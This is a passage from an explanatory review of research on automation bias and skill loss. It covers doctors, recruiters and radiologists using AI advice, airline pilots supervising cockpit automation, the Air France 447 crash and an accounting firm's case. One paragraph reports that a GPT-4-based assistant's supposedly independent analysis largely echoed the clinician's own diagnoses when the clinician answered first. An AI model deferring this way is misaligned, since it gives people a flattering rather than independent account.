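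Two small studies that tested learning more directly give reasons for optimism. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), one group practised cancer diagnosis on 15 cases with full AI assistance and then continued without it. That group was right in 88% of the later cases, compared with 78% for people who had never had AI and 82% for people whose AI only highlighted nodules (small lumps) and estimated the probability of cancer.

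*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes the other study, in which 12 residents learned to rate breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The study is too small to show that software teaches as well as an expert, but software seems to be better than no teacher.

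In Shen and Tamkin's trial, by contrast, programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar library. One possible reason is that seeing many correctly labelled images helps people learn to recognise cancer, and AI can supply the labels, whereas a programmer who accepts finished code skips the problem-solving that would have taught the skill. If so, AI should help trainees more when they compare its answer with their own than when they only confirm it. Wrong labels could also teach them the AI's mistakes.

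Pesapane recommends that residents form their own reading before opening the AI's output and write a one-line note whenever they disagree with it. Reading first does make them practise, though his own experiment gives little reason to think it prevents them from following bad advice. After a year, a department could use the notes to see where its software tends to fail and, once the diagnoses are known, which mistakes its trainees still make.

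## Recruiters and doctors: how carefully people check AI advice

Pesapane recommends reading each image before opening the AI's output, but this takes time on every case, and people have less reason to spend that time if the software is nearly always right. An experiment with recruiters tested whether a better AI tool could therefore lead to worse decisions. Later trials gave doctors a chatbot, sometimes with deliberate mistakes in its advice, and measured how well the doctors diagnosed patients.

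### A better tool and a worse one

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment with 181 professional recruiters hired through an online platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and used their test scores to determine which decisions were right.

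About 45 recruiters were randomly assigned to each of four groups. One group had no AI. The other three received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, depending on the group, and were told how accurate it was. Everyone reviewed four applications without AI, then eight under their group's conditions, and learned after each one whether they had decided correctly. The last 32 applications counted towards the results, and accurate recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20.

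The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The accuracy score runs from 1 to 10 and also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision.

| Group | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Accuracy score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Tool right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Tool right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
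| Tool always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they also decided better is much weaker. Their share of correct decisions was one percentage point higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52), and their lead on the accuracy score was borderline significant (p = 0.06). Both groups clicked on about the same number of items in each application, so recruiters with the weaker tool may have spent the extra time thinking about the same information.

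### When checking stops paying

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a simple model. A recruiter can follow the AI or spend effort C to work out the right answer. If the AI's signal puts the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C, the risk of a mistake outweighs the effort of checking, so the recruiter checks. If the probability is closer to 0 or 1, the recruiter follows the AI.

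A more precise AI produces more probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks less often and misses some of the AI's remaining mistakes. In the model, the recruiter and the AI together decide perfectly if the AI is perfect, or if it is useless, because the recruiter then checks everything. Between these extremes they make mistakes, and over part of that range a better AI makes their joint decisions worse.

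An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the purchasing employee asks a chatbot about 100 contracts. Checking an answer takes her 2 minutes and always reveals any mistake, while repairing the damage from a missed mistake takes her 20 minutes. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, checking saves her time on average when p × 20 is more than 2, which means the chatbot is wrong more than 10% of the time.

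When a chatbot is wrong 15% of the time, checking an answer saves a user 3 minutes on average, so she checks everything and no mistakes get through. When it is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves only 1 minute on average, so she stops checking and five mistakes get through in 100 answers.

She is still better off with the second chatbot, because five repairs take 100 minutes and checking everything would have taken 200. Her decision not to check becomes a problem when mistakes also affect other people. If each mistake also takes 100 minutes of a supplier's time, a check saves the two of them 6 minutes on average, but she has no reason of her own to check. Doctors are in a similar position, since most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis falls on the patient.

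The argument also assumes that checking produces the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification. The simplification matters a lot here because recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. Both imperfect tools were more accurate than that, so a recruiter who looked closely could easily replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

### Were the recruiters careless or too confident?

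Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters reduced the accuracy of a tool that was 85% accurate on its own to 74%, and argues for removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

A rough estimate from the averages in the table is that, for every 100 applications, recruiters with the 85% tool accepted about 7 of its 15 mistakes and overruled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Most of their errors came from trusting the tool too little. The same arithmetic suggests that recruiters with the 75% tool overruled about 23 of its 75 correct recommendations and caught nearly all of its mistakes. That catch rate is hard to believe and may partly reflect rounding.

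Even recruiters who knew their tool was right more than 99% of the time rejected 15% of its recommendations. In Dell'Acqua's model, distrust can only help, because it makes people check, but in the experiment it seems to have done more harm than misplaced trust.

Collins also notes that recruiters were told the better of the two imperfect tools had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". This wording might have changed their behaviour more than the percentages did. Collins expects a repeat of the experiment to reproduce the difference in time but not the difference in accuracy.

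Dell'Acqua reports that experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker tool's benefit, but the margins of error are too wide to confirm this. He also writes in the paper's summary that recruiters with this tool improved with practice, but the detailed results show almost no change in any group between the first and second halves of the scored applications.

In the experiment, recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better than recruiters without AI, though the difference could be chance. Nobody tested them without the tool afterwards, so the experiment provides no evidence that they lost skills. Popular accounts have gone further than these data. Collins quotes a book by Ethan Mollick that says the recruiters with high-quality AI became less skilled in their own judgment and did worse than those without AI.

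### Doctors who can consult a chatbot

Doctors in an early trial also did worse than the AI they had available. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 American doctors in late 2023. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4, and everyone could use their normal references. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps they would take.

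Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The adjusted difference could plausibly be anything from four points worse to eight points better with GPT-4. Both groups also spent a similar amount of time on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but with a prompt that the researchers had refined and the doctors did not have. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed good answers, but as Sánchez notes, the trial did not test these explanations.

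Sánchez found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, but at least two others exist, and both are more favourable to AI:

- *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 58 doctors who had all learned how to use a chatbot.
- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American clinicians a customised GPT-4. It compared its own diagnoses with theirs, pointed out disagreements and commented on each possibility.

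| Trial | AI | Score without AI | Score with AI | Score of AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Trial in Pakistan | Chatbot, December 2024 to May 2025 | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | Customised GPT-4, published 2026 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The doctors in Pakistan gained far more than the Americans in the first trial, perhaps because of their training or because they started from a much lower score. Everyone in the Pakistan trial had the training, so its results cannot separate these two explanations.

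Everett and colleagues used the same cases as Goh and colleagues and credit the new design for their participants' gains. But none of the participants used an ordinary version of GPT-4, and the 75% comes from clinicians' own answers before they saw the AI's. Those clinicians may have improved partly because they looked at the cases a second time.

Everett and colleagues also varied whether the AI or the clinician went first. When the AI went first, clinicians scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Their overall scores did not differ clearly. Among clinicians who went first, these scores rose after they consulted the AI in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

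The AI's answer may also have depended on what the clinician had written. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. So someone who wants an independent opinion from a chatbot should probably describe the case without mentioning their own diagnosis.

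### Does AI shorten deliberation?

In several studies, people took longer when they used a chatbot. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which students with a chatbot spent 505 seconds on a case, compared with 287 for students without one. Those with the chatbot listed the right diagnosis among their top five in 91% of cases, compared with 47% for those without. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues, in which doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but needed more time.

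Some of that time goes into typing questions and reading answers. The recruiters only had to glance at a recommendation, which may be why the 85% tool did not slow them down. A chatbot's answer also gives a doctor more to think about, including diagnoses the doctor had not considered.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In mid-2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors against a chatbot's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

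| | Recommendations without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Score for the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

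As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors, so it cannot show how much the course helped. It also had no group without AI. The doctors who received flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone, since half of the recommendations they received were sound.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to help doctors decide when to check AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating from three other AI models.

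Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). We would expect this from the payoff argument, because a red light means a check is more likely to find an error. But the traffic light has the same weakness as the original advice. If it is usually right, doctors have little reason to look closely at a recommendation marked green, even when all the models have made the same mistake.

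A tool with similar colours has already been tested with real patients. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a study of more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant in their medical record system. Independent experts rated treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the assistant. However, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant and 2.0% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

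The researchers found no sign of harm, with similar rates of hospitalisation and death in both groups. These outcomes are so rare in primary care that a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect, so the result doesn't rule out occasional serious mistakes.

### Checking a source and still getting it wrong

People who put more effort into checking AI advice do not always find its mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Before giving a final answer, the doctors had to judge whether each citation supported CORA's answer.

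The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help they corrected 110 wrong answers, but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These doctors accepted the advice after looking at the evidence and finding it convincing. But the numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the citations. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's answer. If so, the citations did not cause all of the switching.

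A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have made the mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses in a random selection of these. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 39% of the time if they couldn't.

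AI might explain only the difference of 17 percentage points, and even that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). With the assistant, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations, compared with 62% without it, and consultations took 10.7% longer. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The comparison favours the AI because the doctors without it could not use any references.

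*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) provides a larger example, in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of those. That count alone would overstate automation bias, because they had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93. They replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in only 12 readings, while in 477 they went from a wrong diagnosis to a correct one with its help.

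The AI in that study was wrong about 2% of the time, while the researchers in Pakistan planted errors in half the cases. As in the mammography experiments, planting so many errors makes the harm look large, but it may also make participants suspicious. Rare errors do less harm in total, but each one may be harder to catch, as rare cancers are in screening. Pilots who monitor reliable automation face the same problem.

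### What people report about their own thinking

*Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers, from social workers to programmers, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. Each worker described three real examples of using AI at work and how much critical thinking they had done. Those who trusted the AI's accuracy more reported thinking less critically. The researchers were particularly concerned about routine and low-stakes tasks.

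This fits the payoff argument, since people have less to gain from checking when they expect few mistakes or when a mistake would do little harm. But the survey cannot show that trust caused people to think less. An easy task might both make someone confident in the AI and require little thought. People may also misjudge their own effort, just as the developers in METR's study misjudged the time they had saved.

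The article's headline goes well beyond these answers. The survey measured how much thinking people remembered doing, not what they could do without AI. The researchers warned, much as Bainbridge had, that people who lose routine practice may be "atrophied and unprepared" when something unusual happens, but this was a prediction.

### Radiologists who questioned the AI

AI can also make people think harder, especially when it disagrees with them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists at a large American hospital. Three departments used AI, one to look for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one to estimate bone age from X-rays. In all three, the AI's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

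The radiologists looking for lung cancer then investigated the disagreement by comparing the AI's finding with what they knew and could see for themselves. They regularly took its results into account in their final judgement. Radiologists in the other two departments did not question the AI's results in this way or use them in their own reasoning.

The study describes one hospital, and the departments had different tools and diagnostic problems, so it can't establish why only one of them worked this way. It also doesn't show that the lung radiologists' extra deliberation made their diagnoses more accurate.

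The payoff argument gives one reason why disagreement might prompt deliberation. When a radiologist and an AI give different answers, at least one is wrong, so a check is more likely to find a mistake than in an average case. But if the radiologist sees the AI's answer before forming a judgement, there may be no disagreement to notice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first.

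The clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial nevertheless did at least as well when the AI answered first, probably because its answers were usually better than theirs. The better order may therefore depend on how often the AI is wrong and whether the person can tell. A hospital that wants radiologists to investigate disagreements also has to give them time, which takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

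## Airline pilots: attention and manual flying under automation

Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades, so researchers have had time to study how well pilots monitor it and what they can still do without it. When experienced captains and first officers flew a simulator with the automation off, they handled the controls fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and working out what had failed.

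### What the crew still does

On an airliner such as the Boeing 747-400, pilots enter the route into a flight management computer before departure, as a series of points with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and starts the next leg when the aircraft reaches each point. A flight director shows which control movements would keep the aircraft on the route, so a pilot who steers by it is taking a machine's advice. The pilot can also delegate those movements to the autopilot and autothrottle. Another system monitors the aircraft for faults and recommends responses to many of them.

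The crew still has to program these systems, check their work and take over if they fail. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe two ways this lets pilots stay in practice in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Many airlines let pilots turn off some of the automation occasionally. Procedures also require pilots to check the computer, for example by roughly calculating for themselves where to begin the descent. Pilots who do these checks properly practise navigation on every flight, but they lose that practice if they leave the computer unchecked.

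### Why people stop watching

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

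After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They were therefore able to spot the failures, and probably missed so many when they had other tasks because steering and fuel took up their attention.

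This result only partly fits Dell'Acqua's argument that people check less when mistakes are rarer. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so they had many failures to find. People may stop watching a machine closely once it has behaved the same way for long enough, whether or not it works well.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

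In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared 80 students on a similar simulation to find out how many events people would miss without automation. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The other half had to watch the gauges and the map on their own. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told students with the aid that it was fallible and that the gauges were always right.

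Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average they thought the aid announced about 81% of events, below the actual 94%, so they had not assumed it was perfect.

The aid still improved the students' overall results. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students with the aid gave 83 correct responses and those without it gave 72. On the other 12, students with the aid were right about half the time and those without it almost always. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on the first group of events and about six fewer on the second. A similar net gain could make automation worthwhile in a real cockpit, but this calculation treats all events as equally important,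 and some aircraft failures are far more serious than others.

### Flying by hand

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each pilot spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying an arrival, an approach and a missed approach at Memphis, an airport most of them had never flown to. In a missed approach, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away.

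All 16 pilots said they had practised extensively without the autopilot or flight director when they first trained. Eleven still turned off the autopilot at least sometimes to keep their skills sharp, but only two also turned off the flight director. None practised navigating by radio beacons, the older method that the flight management computer has largely replaced.

The table shows how many times pilots made an error large enough to matter in a real flight. In the first four rows, they flew by hand without a flight director, though the computer still supplied the route. In the other rows, they navigated without the computer.

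| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during the arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned altitude during the arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned speed during the arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned speed during the missed approach | 12 of 32 |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude for the approach | 3 of 16 |
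| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

Pilots flew the arrival and approach by hand quite well. They missed seven of 48 speed assignments during the arrival, compared with four of 48 with the autopilot on, a difference that was not statistically significant. The missed approach was harder because a lot happens quickly. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director, compared with two of 32 with it.

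These results resemble those of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues used as their model. The pilots trained until they were proficient and then did not fly for four months. They kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and moving the controls, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight got significantly worse.

The evidence that recent practice improves hand-flying is mixed. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and performance on the arrival or the approach. But with 16 pilots they could have detected only a large effect, and only two pilots practised without the flight director. They compare the lapses they saw with the "rustiness" that Ebbatson and colleagues found in a 2010 study of airline pilots' manual handling and recent flying experience. In both studies, few of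 the lapses would have mattered in operation.

By a rough calculation, the 747 pilots had also each flown nearly 5,000 hours in aircraft without a flight management computer, an advantage that younger pilots may lack. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if future pilots get less basic training in hand-flying. Bainbridge had a similar worry about later generations of plant operators.

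### Keeping track of the flight

Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error. Almost all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment and reach the beacon, so they had not forgotten the basic procedure. They mostly went wrong when they had to look at the chart again, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an instruction to descend, said it aloud and then failed to carry it out. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

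The researchers also created three instrument failures after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots. In the first, the altimeter on the pilot's side gave a false reading. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 clearly compared it with the other altimeters. All five of the others strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11. When the heading indicator failed, 15 pilots noticed, but only nine correctly diagnosed the fault.

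The pilots were good at noticing a problem but worse at investigating it. Those who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues think these pilots' navigation skills may have faded because they got out of the habit of following the computer's work. If so, checking the computer carefully would help preserve the skill.

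Another possibility is that these pilots were less attentive that day, which would explain both the wandering and the errors without any loss of skill. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be anything from very weak to very strong. Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation, so it shows that experienced pilots had trouble with these tasks but not how much ability they had lost. Some loss is likely, because they all remembered learning to navigate by beacon.

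A real crew might also have caught more of the errors. A 747 pilot in the other simulator seat did routine tasks on request, but the researchers had told this pilot not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

### Two pilots and one machine

A second pilot may not help as expected, because groups that judged criminal defendants with a shared AI adviser followed its wrong predictions more often than individuals did. Skitka ran a version of the flight experiment with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the displays while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties.

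Overall, participants missed on average 1.9 of the six unannounced events and followed on average 3.3 of the six wrong instructions. The pairs were not significantly better than the individuals at noticing the events or rejecting the instructions. One possible reason is social loafing, in which people make less effort when they share responsibility for a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as individuals.

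The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a reduction of half an error per pair. The students had also never worked as a crew, and the arithmetic gave the second student less time to watch. NASA researchers ran a parallel study with professional pilots and found that crews of two still made such errors. But no pilots worked alone in that study, so it cannot show whether a second pilot reduced them.

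Skitka also tried three kinds of training and a reminder on the screen:

| What students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.8 |
| They had to check the aid's instructions | 3.3 |
| How people over-rely on such aids, and that they had to check | 2.6 |

Only the third kind clearly helped. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and none of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), reports the same pattern. This makes sense because an instruction at least prompts people to check something, while they have to watch constantly to catch an event that the aid has not announced.

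Airlines also train crews to work together, through what is known as crew resource management. Shively, Lachter and colleagues describe it as a way to get teams to make effective use of everyone's opinions and abilities. The industry developed this training after a series of accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault. It addresses whether one person who notices that something is wrong can get the other to act, a problem that Skitka's experiment hardly touched. On Air France flight 447, one pilot noticed the error early but could not get it corrected.

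### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority (BEA), reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the emergency, leaving two copilots in charge. The one flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, and the other was 37 and had 6,547. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed displayed on the left side fell within moments from about 275 knots to 60, but the aircraft was still flying normally at about 35,000 feet.

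The pilot flying took the controls and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The other pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. The other pilot then went back to the instruments and tried to call the captain.

At 2:10:51 a continuous warning began to sound that the aircraft was close to a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and a pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The pilot flying applied full power but kept pulling the nose up. About a minute after the autopilot had disconnected, the airspeed displays were working again and agreed with each other, but by then the fault in the probes was no longer the main problem. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

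When the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three pilots ever mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The table separates the parts of this sequence that could reflect missing skill or practice from the other causes that BEA describes.

| What happened | Possible gaps in skill or practice | Other causes |
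|---|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected | None | Ice probably blocked the speed probes |
| The pilot flying pulled up and kept climbing | Poor manual handling and little grasp of how an aircraft behaves at high altitude | Sudden workload, and perhaps fear of flying too fast |
| Nobody followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed | They did not connect the symptoms with the procedure | The message screen did not display a procedure |
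| Nobody reacted correctly to the stall warning | Pilots rarely encounter an approaching stall after their initial training | A different alarm had filled the cockpit with noise, and the flight director was indicating nose up |
| The stall continued after the captain returned | He did not recognise it either | He had missed the start, and the stall warning kept stopping and starting |

The last row includes an especially misleading feature of the aircraft. At extreme angles, the computers rejected the speed measurements as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot flying briefly lowered the nose, as he should have, the measurements became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse.

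Automation bias may have contributed too. BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the flight director after its display reappeared, without checking whether its advice made sense. The procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends turning the flight director off for this reason. He may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall. In normal operation its computers prevent a stall, but they stopped doing so when the speed readings failed, and he may not have realised what that meant.

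It is harder to tell whether the pilots had lost a skill through years of automation. Safety planning relied on pilots remembering how to recognise and respond to a stall despite having very little exposure to one. Pilots would seldom encounter a stall at high altitude even if they always flew by hand, so the crew may never have learned this skill well. BEA argues that a better understanding of the physics of high-altitude flight, gained in training, could have helped them considerably. The pilot flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings, but these figures do not separate manual from automated flying.

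The third failure in Casner and colleagues' simulator was similar. They blocked the system that measures airspeed, which made every speed display wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off. Half resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the other half had between four and 13. Fourteen lowered the nose after the first warning, but only five added power.

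Most of the 747 pilots therefore still had the basic reaction that the Air France crew needed. The comparison is limited because the 747 pilots were far more experienced, knew they were in a simulator, and may have heard about the accident. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session had more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76), so attention may matter in an emergency as well as in routine navigation.

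The two Air France copilots also had trouble working together. The BEA found the request to descend imprecise because it didn't give a target altitude or nose angle. Neither pilot clearly told the other what he was trying to do. At one point the second copilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so. Better crew training might have helped even if neither man's flying had improved.

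### The safety record

Fatal accidents per flight have become far rarer over the decades as autopilots and flight management computers spread through airline fleets. Returning to routine hand-flying could easily cause more accidents than it prevented, because tired pilots make mistakes in navigation and control that computers rarely make.

However, the safety record does not show that pilots have kept their skills. Engines, weather information, air traffic control and collision warnings also improved over the same period. And if automation prevents a hundred accidents while loss of skill causes two, the total still falls. Airlines can keep most of the benefit of automation and try to prevent those two accidents by having pilots practise flying manually when conditions are easy.

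### Practising without the automation

American regulators have encouraged manual flying for more than a decade. Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…* traces the advice to a 2013 alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which the agency updated in 2017. In February 2022, the FAA published draft guidance that suggested more opportunities to fly by hand. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that the agency cited persistent weaknesses in how crews manage automation.

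The FAA published the final version, *Flightpath Management*, in November 2022, and it is still the agency's active guidance. It covers manual flying, managing automated systems, monitoring by pilots, and managing the aircraft's energy (its combination of speed and height). Energy management is relevant to Air France 447, whose pilot exchanged speed for height until the aircraft could no longer stay up.

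The guidance recommends practices to airlines, charter operators and training centres but does not require a set number of hand-flown hours. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* described the draft as not prescriptive. Each airline can therefore decide how much its pilots practise, and has reason to be cautious because hand-flying on passenger flights adds to the crew's workload.

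There is little direct evidence that such guidance preserves skills. Researchers would need to compare pilots whose airlines adopted more manual flying with similar pilots whose airlines did not, testing both groups with the automation off. Casner and colleagues' results offer some indication of which practice is likely to help. Most of their pilots practised with the autopilot off but the flight director on, so they moved the controls themselves but followed the flight director's cues about which movements to make. The researchers think this probably isn't enough to keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, and recommend some practice with both systems off.

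Even hand-flying practice would mostly train the skills that had survived best, because a pilot can hand-fly an approach well while the flight management computer tracks the position and chooses the next leg. To practise navigation, the pilot has to do both without the computer. Casner and colleagues suggest doing this in flight or during regular training, and they cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain such skills. A cheap simulator would also let pilots practise unfamiliar instrument failures, which they would not deliberately create with passengers aboard.

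They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, which would give them practice on every flight at no extra cost. They are unsure whether people can do this, since it would require concentrating for hours at a time on a system that hardly ever fails.

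## An accounting firm: skills found missing when the software was withdrawn

Accountants who check software's work can read a finished report at any time before sending it, so they don't have to concentrate for hours as pilots do. At one Finnish firm, the accountants largely stopped reading the reports, which were almost always right. When the firm withdrew the software after seven years, they could no longer do some of the work themselves.

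### What the software did

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first reported the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) analyses it more fully. The researchers call the firm AccComp and give everyone in it a false name. AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees and kept the accounts of other companies, including energy producers.

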